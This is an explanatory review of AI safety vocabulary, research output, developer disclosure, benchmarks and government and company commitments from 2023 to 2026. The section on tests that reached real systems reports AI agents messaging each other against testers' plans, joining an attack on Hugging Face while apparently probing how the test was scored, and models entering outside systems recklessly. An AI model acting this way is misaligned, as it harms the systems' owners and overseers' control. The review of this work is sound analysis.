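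None of this shows whether "confabulation" would make users more careful than "hallucination", or whether "frontier AI" alarms people more than "advanced AI". Both questions would be easy to test by changing a single word, as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines. Until someone does, the argument over these terms rests mostly on assumptions about what they suggest to readers.

### Did the loose words do harm?

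The case that these words do harm is strongest in law. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's terms, argues that definitions can affect how well a law works and whether anyone can enforce it. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) objects that the word "AI" covers both a chatbot that talks to children and a program that sets prices, which makes it easy to forget that they do different kinds of harm and need different rules. Gupta and colleagues warn of confusion when a model falls under the rules in France but not in the United States.

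European and American officials might still have chosen limits ten times apart if they had used the same term, because they disagreed about how many models to cover. Lawmakers can also define a word however they like, whatever it means elsewhere. Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" because the European Union was already giving it its own legal meaning.

Fields don't usually need agreed definitions to make progress. John McCarthy and his colleagues introduced "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal in 1955, and Schuett observes that the term still has no generally accepted definition. This suggests that a field's vocabulary can stay loose even as the field matures. Schuett thinks that, outside the law, the term can mean whatever people generally take it to mean. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* takes a similarly flexible approach to "frontier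 AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence", and recommends different terms for different purposes.

Vague terms seem to have done less damage than terms that implied an answer. "Foundation model" is vague about how broad the data must be, but this has caused little trouble except in drafting rules. The mid-2023 definition of "frontier AI" included a danger that critics disputed. Because "alignment" referred to more than one problem, good results on one could sound like progress on another. A listener can ask what the speaker would count as evidence against using either term. For "frontier AI", a speaker who means relative test scores will give a different answer from one who means a threat to public safety.

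## What researchers published and what developers disclosed

Estimates of how much AI research concerns safety range from about 2 per cent to about 8 per cent. They differ partly because the share grew and partly because teams defined "safety" and "AI research" differently. Developers' own documents raise a similar problem, since a company can test a model heavily but publish little that anyone can compare with a rival's results.

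### The 2 per cent figure

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a program to identify safety research in a large collection of English-language articles on AI. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 safety articles came out between 2017 and 2022, and that output rose by 315 per cent over the period. The rest of AI research was growing too, so safety still made up only about 2 per cent of the total. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the number of safety articles at 45,000 for 2018 to 2023 and their share again at about 2 per cent.

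About 2 per cent of AI research concerned safety, even under a fairly broad definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes bias, explainability and resistance to bad data as well as alignment with human values, so a paper on a credit-scoring program that discriminates would count. The definition leaves out most privacy research, most policy research, and abstract arguments about what fairness means.

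Still, the total probably includes many articles that apply an existing AI method to a problem such as predicting crop yields, and nobody would expect their authors to contribute to safety research. The worldwide figure also combines countries with very different shares. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that 5 per cent of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021 were about safety, compared with 1 per cent of Chinese papers.

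Safety's share of AI research appears slightly higher in more recent data. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese authors from 2019 to 2024. ETO counts 261,681 American and 459,932 Chinese articles on all AI topics for the same years, so safety's share was about 4.5 per cent in the United States and 1.5 per cent in China. American authors contributed to 21 per cent of the world's safety articles and 14 per cent of its AI articles, which implies that safety made up about 3 per cent of AI articles worldwide.

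### The rise at the main conferences

AI researchers publish much of their most prominent work at a few large conferences, where safety research has grown much faster. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, covers 55,794 papers accepted at three of these conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model sorted the papers into several classes by title and abstract. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year.

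| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026. They would have accepted about 40 if safety's share of accepted papers had stayed at its 2019 level, so nearly all the increase came from safety's larger share. On popular news sites, by contrast, most of the increase in talk of danger after ChatGPT came from growth in AI coverage overall.

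The count rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024. Conferences take months to review papers, so researchers did much of the work behind the 2024 figure in 2023, the year of GPT-4 and the open letters. The count doesn't show how much of the rise came from the warnings and how much from the chatbots, which gave researchers something new to study.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found a similar rise at ten conferences, from 0.5 per cent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. The two counts are not fully independent, because both relied on DeepSeek language models and used only titles and abstracts. Silva checked the results with a model from another family, which agreed on 98 per cent of decisions about whether to include a paper as safety or ethics research. A person then reviewed 131 labels on which the two models disagreed, and chose the original model's label in 73 per cent of cases.

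A more serious problem is that both counts define safety mainly in terms of highly capable AI systems, which hardly existed in 2019. Suppose a conference accepts 3,000 papers, of which 100 are about language models and 5 of those are about safety. Some years later it accepts 12,000, of which 4,000 are about language models and 200 of those are about safety. Safety's share of all papers has risen tenfold, but its share of language model papers is still 5 per cent. Neither count includes safety's share of language model papers, so neither shows whether language model researchers have become more interested in safety.

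A broader measure shows no rise. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, uses keywords to find papers on privacy, fairness, explainability, security and safety. These subjects made up about 8 per cent of papers at the large general conferences in 2025, roughly the same proportion as in 2019. Perhaps researchers at these conferences have given harm a steady share of their attention, but have moved from older problems to the behaviour of chatbots.

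But the keywords may also be missing newer work, since a list of terms can easily fall behind when researchers keep inventing new ones. The keywords matched 641 papers on security and safety at six conferences in 2025, fewer than the 744 safety papers the language model found at three of them.

### What the safety papers are about

Very little of this research directly concerns the catastrophes described in the open letters. Silva found that 72 per cent of safety papers were about three subjects: working out what happens inside a model, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and training it to behave as intended. Only 28 of 2,182 papers were mainly about controlling uncooperative systems, deception by models, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons. The LessWrong count has more papers on the same four subjects, but they make up only about 4 per cent of its safety papers.

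Conferences give an incomplete picture, because people who work on loss of control often publish in company reports, online preprints and forums instead. Research on a model's inner workings may also help detect deception, even if the abstract doesn't mention it.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) also found that safety research is broader than its reputation. They searched two academic databases up to 1 November 2023, added papers from the references of well-known work, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails when the picture is corrupted. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that treating AI safety as a synonym for preventing extinction puts off researchers who care about safety but doubt the more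 extreme predictions.

Their method somewhat favoured this result. They searched for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so they were bound to find many robustness papers by people who may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. They also left out most preprints and all forum discussions. Their finding fairly describes peer-reviewed work under a wide definition, but it is less informative about the community that took the name "AI safety".

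Silva criticises the field's scope on different grounds, saying that it treats a hypothetical catastrophe as a safety problem and racism as a lesser matter of bias. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race in the abstract and none names Black communities. About 11 per cent of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

Part of that difference came from how the classes were defined. Under the instructions given to the language model, most research on social bias went in the ethics class, and a mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people. Silva acknowledges this, and therefore also examined the words used in papers on race, whatever their class. Only 3 of 254 described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others had found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, work badly for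 speakers of African American English, which seems to be a safety problem too.

These figures give little support to the idea that safety research has displaced research on present harms. Between 2020 and 2025, ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 a year, while their share of all papers stayed between roughly 5 and 7 per cent. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, overtaking ethics papers in 2025. At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2 per cent.

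### How separate the two communities are

Safety and ethics researchers attend many of the same conferences but may not work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure this with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", then used a language model to remove papers that weren't mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers, or 6.3 per cent. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

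They then drew a network in which a link joins any two people who have written a paper together. Homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, is the proportion of links that stay within a community:

homophily = (safety–safety links + ethics–ethics links) / all links

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people who both focus exclusively on safety or both focus exclusively on ethics. If the two communities were about the same size and people chose their co-authors regardless of field, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

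That conclusion doesn't fit their own labels. They included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and classed 51 per cent of them as mixed because their papers matched both the safety and the ethics keyword lists. Authors counted as purely safety or purely ethics only if none of their papers matched a keyword on the other list. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author therefore couldn't have written a paper together, because it would have had to match both lists, making both authors mixed. If the calculation had covered only the pure authors, homophily would have been 100 per cent.

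The calculation probably assigned each mixed author to the closer group. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. For every 100 links between the communities, these figures imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 per cent, are within a community. The numbers fit exactly if there are only two groups, but many people in each group would then have worked on both subjects.

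Co-authors are also likely to get the same label simply because they share a paper. If a coin toss labelled every paper "safety" or "ethics", each author had written two papers, and another coin toss settled ties, two people who shared one paper would get the same label 62.5 per cent of the time. Part of the gap between 50 and 83.1 per cent therefore comes from the method.

The keywords add further errors. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, though researchers may use either word for the same problem. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords caught 91 per cent of safety papers and 80 per cent of ethics papers, but they also picked up 41 and 56 per cent of the papers they should have left out. The language model removed many of these, and its decisions matched those of human annotators more than 90 per cent of the time. It didn't replace the keyword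 labels of the papers that remained. (Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between their two annotators, but that is 111 matches out of 120, the plain percentage that kappa is supposed to correct.)

Other results from the same network suggest a narrower divide. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs connect, below the 21.5 per cent found when the labels are shuffled at random. But the figure for pairs within ethics is only 15.0 per cent, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a small elite connects the two fields, with the top 1 per cent of authors on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure is 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration would appear in the network whatever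 subjects the authors studied.

### From model cards to system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that gives a model's intended uses, test results and limits. They designed it when most AI systems performed a single task. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) note in *EvalCards* that the original format covers ethical considerations but has no dedicated section for safety tests. It also does not require developers to specify how they prompted a model, although the prompting method can change the model's score considerably.

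Dhar and colleagues designed their own card to see what developers disclose in practice, and filled it in from the published results for several models. For OLMo 2, an open American model with 7 billion parameters, they recorded nine results on ability and one on safety. For Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, they recorded eleven on ability and none on safety. They found no outside risk assessment for either. A developer can therefore publish the usual test results and still tell readers almost nothing about safety.

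OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 departed sharply from this by covering the model's risks in a separate document. OpenAI has continued the practice with other products, such as its agent Operator in 2025. However, the company's vocabulary has narrowed. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of how OpenAI writes about ethics, found that the three publications that mentioned "ethics" most dated from 2018 to 2020, and two of them had co-authors from outside the company. OpenAI's writing for broader audiences mostly referred to safety instead.

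A long system card can describe dangers that no standard test covers and explain what the developer did about them. But the company that wants to release the model also chooses the tests, decides which results to include and writes the explanation. The extra detail about risk is useful to a careful reader, but it may not help anyone decide which of two models is safer.

### Thirty-six results against five

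A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that anyone can give to any model to compare it with others. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven prominent models had published results on nine benchmarks of general ability and nine of responsible AI. The table below shows how many results it found for each model.

| Model | Ability benchmarks, of 9 | Responsible-AI benchmarks, of 9 |
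|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

Developers had reported 57 per cent of the possible results for ability and 8 per cent of those for responsible AI. Stanford HAI describes reporting on ability as almost universal, which is true in the sense that developers reported at least one result for six of the seven models. Some companies reported much more than others, and Meta and Mistral reported only three results each for Llama and Mistral. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

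The list of responsible-AI benchmarks includes BBQ, which tests for social bias; StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to users who try to get round a model's refusals; and MakeMePay, in which a model tries to talk another party into handing over money. It also includes SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that could as easily count as a test of ability. Moving SimpleQA to the other list would change the totals a little, but the gap between them would still be large.

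A blank also doesn't show that a developer ignored the subject. Companies sometimes stop using a benchmark because nearly every model does well on it. On HELM Safety, a standard collection that includes BBQ, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. A company could reasonably decide that its customers would learn little from another result in that range. Fairness is particularly hard to reduce to one number, because a measure that suits hiring software may make no sense for medical diagnosis.

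### Tests that outsiders can't compare

The strongest argument for developers is that they run extensive safety tests of their own. Stanford HAI accepts this, and mentions internal evaluations, attacks by expert testers and research on alignment. OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4 for months before its release, but that work would have filled almost none of the responsible-AI columns in such a table. Private tests may also be better than public ones in some respects, since a developer can't accidentally train a model on unpublished questions and can change them as the model improves.

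People outside the companies cannot compare their test results without seeing the requests and the rules for scoring the answers. If one company reports that its model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests and another reports 95 per cent, the second model could still be safer, because it may have been tested on requests that were harder to recognise as harmful.

Even results on public benchmarks are often hard to check. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They looked for basic details that another tester would need to repeat the work, such as the maximum answer length and the setting that controls a model's randomness. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure.

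Developers gave the fewest basic details. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers supplied none of them, while the outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent. For 98.2 per cent of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no other result to check it against. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their results differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold. That threshold does not account for chance variation, so some of these differences may not mean much.

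Developers were the only source for just 0.8 per cent of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 12.5 per cent on general benchmarks and 15.1 per cent on benchmarks of agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Independent testers therefore supply much of the public information on safety that developers leave out. But they can only test models they can use, and they usually do so after release, too late to influence whether a model is released.

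According to Stanford HAI's summary of one set of outside tests, several leading models earned ratings of "good" or "very good" in ordinary use on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Every model did worse when testers tried to get round the safeguards. A company that published only the ratings for ordinary use would be telling the truth but would still give customers the wrong idea of how its model behaves under attack.

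### More about risks, less about how the model was built

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they made a model, what it can do and what happens after release. According to Stanford HAI, the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. That year, IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while the chatbot company xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

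An average can fall because an index adds secretive companies or harder questions. Without the four lowest scorers of 2025, the other nine companies still average only about 51, so a few secretive companies can't account for the whole fall. Changes in the questions might explain some of the rest. The scores measure how much a company discloses, so they don't show whether its models are well designed or dangerous.

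The scores varied widely by subject. Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 each earned 60 per cent of the available points for disclosing risks and 80 per cent for describing safeguards in the model, but only 25 per cent for disclosing capabilities, presumably because the index asks for more than a list of benchmark scores. Both scored zero on the computation used in training and on the properties of the training data. These zeros are easier to interpret than the scores for risks and capabilities, categories with so few questions that one answer can move a score by 20 points or more.

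OpenAI had also written at length about GPT-4's risks while keeping most details of its training secret. At least these two companies now devote more of their disclosures to safety, but outsiders still lack information they would need to study where the risks come from. New laws in California and elsewhere require some disclosure about safety, but a company can describe its precautions in detail without saying what went into the model.

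### Recorded incidents

Disclosure before release matters partly because released systems sometimes cause harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. Until 2022 it had recorded fewer than 100 a year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor that automatically searches the news in several languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, and also shows a sharp rise.

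Stanford HAI describes how Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced antisemitic remarks and praise for Adolf Hitler in July 2025 after an update relaxed its safety filters. xAI removed the posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. A few months later, the company published no results for Grok 4.1 on any of the eighteen benchmarks in the comparison. Users and regulators therefore had no shared test to judge whether the newer model was less likely to do the same.

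The totals are a poor measure of how dangerous AI has become. Many more people use it than in 2022, so the number of failures could rise even if each use had become safer. Both collections also rely heavily on news reports, and the news now covers AI far more than it did before ChatGPT. In a survey of businesses by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, the share reporting an AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Among businesses that had at least one, however, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent.

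## What governments and laboratories committed to, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, governments and AI companies signed or issued many documents about safety, but only a few were legally binding. In a declaration, governments state what they believe and intend. A company that breaks a voluntary public promise risks little except its reputation. An enforceable duty comes from a law or an official order, and a regulator or court can penalise anyone who ignores it. Something a company has promised to do, such as publish a safety plan, may be required by law the following year.

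### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by playing a recording of his cloned voice. Software had made the clone from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal calls ChatGPT's apparent reasoning impressive, then asks what would have happened if it had endorsed a Ukrainian surrender.

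The witnesses wanted to regulate different things. Sam Altman suggested that the government consider licences and compulsory tests for models above some level of capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Gary Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine models before release, much as researchers test a drug in clinical trials.

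The opening exchanges of the hearing gave little sign that talk of extinction was taking up legislators' time, as its critics had feared it would. Blumenthal listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud, and called the loss of jobs perhaps his biggest nightmare. He then quoted an old warning of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Marcus pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear. The hearing took place two weeks before the extinction statement, so it can't show what legislators discussed afterwards.

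The hearing imposed no duties on anyone. Altman testified under oath, but he was only making suggestions.

### An order and a declaration

President Biden went further on 30 October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to make companies that were developing or planning to develop the most powerful models report their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and how the models did in tests for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

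Until officials set better limits, the order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster exactly at the second limit, running at its full theoretical speed, would reach the first in

10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds

or between 11 and 12 days. Real clusters run below their theoretical speed, so training would take longer. The rule on clusters could therefore tell the government who was able to train such a model before anyone had done so.

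This duty was meant to be enforceable under a law on national defence production, but it covered only reporting. A company whose model did badly in a test had to disclose the result and describe any precautions it had taken, but the rule did not forbid it to release the model.

The order also covered many issues besides dangerous models, including discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and fraud. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions assigned to over 50 federal bodies.

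Two days after Biden signed the order, governments met at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union, notably including the rival powers the United States and China, agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or not. It also calls bias, privacy and fairness critically important issues. The governments resolved to cooperate and encouraged developers to be open about their plans for managing dangerous abilities, but did not require developers to do anything.

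Fewer governments joined the more specific statement on testing from the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or their divisions, but not China. Ministers also told the UK Parliament that Britain had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test models and do research. The United States set up its own institute.

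Four leading developers had voluntarily agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the institute that access. When the magazine asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the latest agreements "speak for themselves".

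### The Seoul promises

Those agreements came from a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Zhipu, a Chinese company, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would do the following:

1. assess the risks of its most capable models, including before release;
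2. set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable;
3. explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
4. neither develop nor release a model if it could not do so.

On paper, the last item goes further than Biden's reporting rule because it includes a promise to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds. One company might set its threshold at a model that could help a trained chemist make a poison gas, and another at a model that could help someone with no training. The same model might cross the first threshold but not the second, and both companies would be keeping their word. The text also lets companies withhold details that would reveal sensitive commercial information, if the harm to the company would outweigh the benefit to society.

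The companies had promised to publish their plans by the next summit, in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, including ten of the original 16 signatories. The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some of them may have published documents that METR didn't count as safety policies, but going by this list, more than a third of the original signatories were at least ten months late.

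The Seoul summit does not account for all the plans that did appear, since several companies had begun publishing them in September 2023. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### Washington and Paris change the subject

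Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the notes to federal law in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed a replacement, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to sustain "global AI dominance" for the sake of prosperity, competitiveness and national security. It described some existing policies as barriers to innovation. Officials had to review everything done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The word "safe" appears in the replacement only in the title of Biden's order.

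Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. The Seoul promises had no legal force, but they outlived the order because no new president could revoke them. An executive order can impose legal duties, which are stronger than promises while in force, but those duties may not last long.

In February, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated three days before the meeting, is a declaration, like the Bletchley text. It lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation, jobs and the environment. One of the six is to make AI safe, as well as open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, secure and trustworthy. The statement also praises the earlier summits' work on safety and promises to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", but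 does not refer to catastrophe.

At the Paris AI summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* (2025). He argued that excessive regulation would stop innovators from taking the risks that a new industrial revolution needed. CyberScoop's *Paris AI Summit* reported that the administration was putting innovation and competition with China ahead of safety.

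Others at the summit still spoke about danger. *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) quotes Admiral Pierre Vandier of NATO, who feared that unless people learned to control AI, "we will lose control of everything". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said AI had to be safe, but also promised to cut red tape. Altman, who had suggested licensing to the Senate less than two years before, said Europeans didn't have to regulate more. He was no longer asking for new rules, though this didn't strictly contradict his earlier position, because Europe already had a comprehensive AI law and the United States did not.

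More than 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement. The United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and left out harder questions about national security. Britain therefore refused partly because it thought the statement covered too little of the danger, whereas Vance thought governments were already too cautious.

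### Two institutes drop "safety" from their names

Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he presented the change as a way to protect the public from people who would use AI against them and to help the economy grow. The government expected more people to use AI as public confidence grew. On the same day it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

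Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. But according to the announcement, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* notes that Rishi Sunak had promised in 2023 that it would study social harms such as bias and misinformation as well as the most extreme risks. Either the institute had been studying bias and its work would change, or the government had not kept Sunak's promise.

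Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that the new remit could leave many harms unaddressed. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought that neglecting such problems might turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, said the change downgraded ethics.

The institute kept working on the most severe risks and dropped a present harm, which is roughly what critics of extinction talk had warned of. This only weakly supports their argument, because ministers justified the choice by citing weapons, crime and economic growth rather than extinction. The institute also took on more work on another present harm, the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

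The American institute changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He promised that security standards would no longer limit innovators, and also that AI systems would remain secure by national standards. The next day, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory".

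Much of the testing was due to continue. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and check models for abilities that could threaten national security. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in rivals' systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the change as a new name for the same mission.

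That was partly right, but the centre's mission had also narrowed. Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Biden's order had also listed the risk that models might use deception to escape human control. In mid-2025 an official could reasonably have said that nobody had demonstrated that danger outside a laboratory.

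### State laws

While the federal government withdrew rules, some American states turned parts of the Seoul promises into law. The details below come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

| State and law | Main duties for large developers | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
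| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

All three create enforceable duties. Developers that published safety plans in 2024 did so to keep a promise, but California law now requires the plans. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The fine alone is unlikely to worry a large developer, although the publicity might.

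The audits in Illinois could matter more, because an independent auditor can at least check whether a company did what it said it would. Developers have so far chosen most of their own tests and decided which results to publish. An audit is less useful if the company's plan was weak. None of the duties in the table limits how capable a model may be.

Europe's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, had already created enforceable duties for the largest general-purpose models.

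### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

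Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had ignored signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

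The companies ran these tests to learn what the models could do, and the tests themselves caused the harm. Governments at Bletchley had treated testing mainly as a precaution, but the incidents in the summer of 2026 made it clear that testing a capable agent needs precautions of its own. They also made it harder to leave loss of control off a list of demonstrable risks, even though the agents were pursuing the tasks they had been given and not a larger plan against people.

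California's was the only one of the three state laws in force that summer. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents. The two countries' presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

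The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In writing, then, the two governments committed to less than they had at Bletchley, where both signed the same text. The incident channel may be more useful than either statement, but only if both governments report incidents through it.

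### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026 Dario Amodei told CBS News that the speed of AI progress was a "warning sign that we need to slow down". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, explains that the company wanted time to improve its safeguards. The pause letter of 2023 had asked every laboratory to stop for at least six months. Anthropic was now doing something similar alone, for about a quarter of that time.

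Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. He wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on "how carefully it is trained", how well its developers can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He set out both principles for legislation and voluntary steps. The training delay is voluntary, so Anthropic could shorten it without breaking any law.

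In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and work at other companies continue in the meantime. But Amodei's stated aim was to be better prepared for the next model, and six weeks of security work could help with that even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

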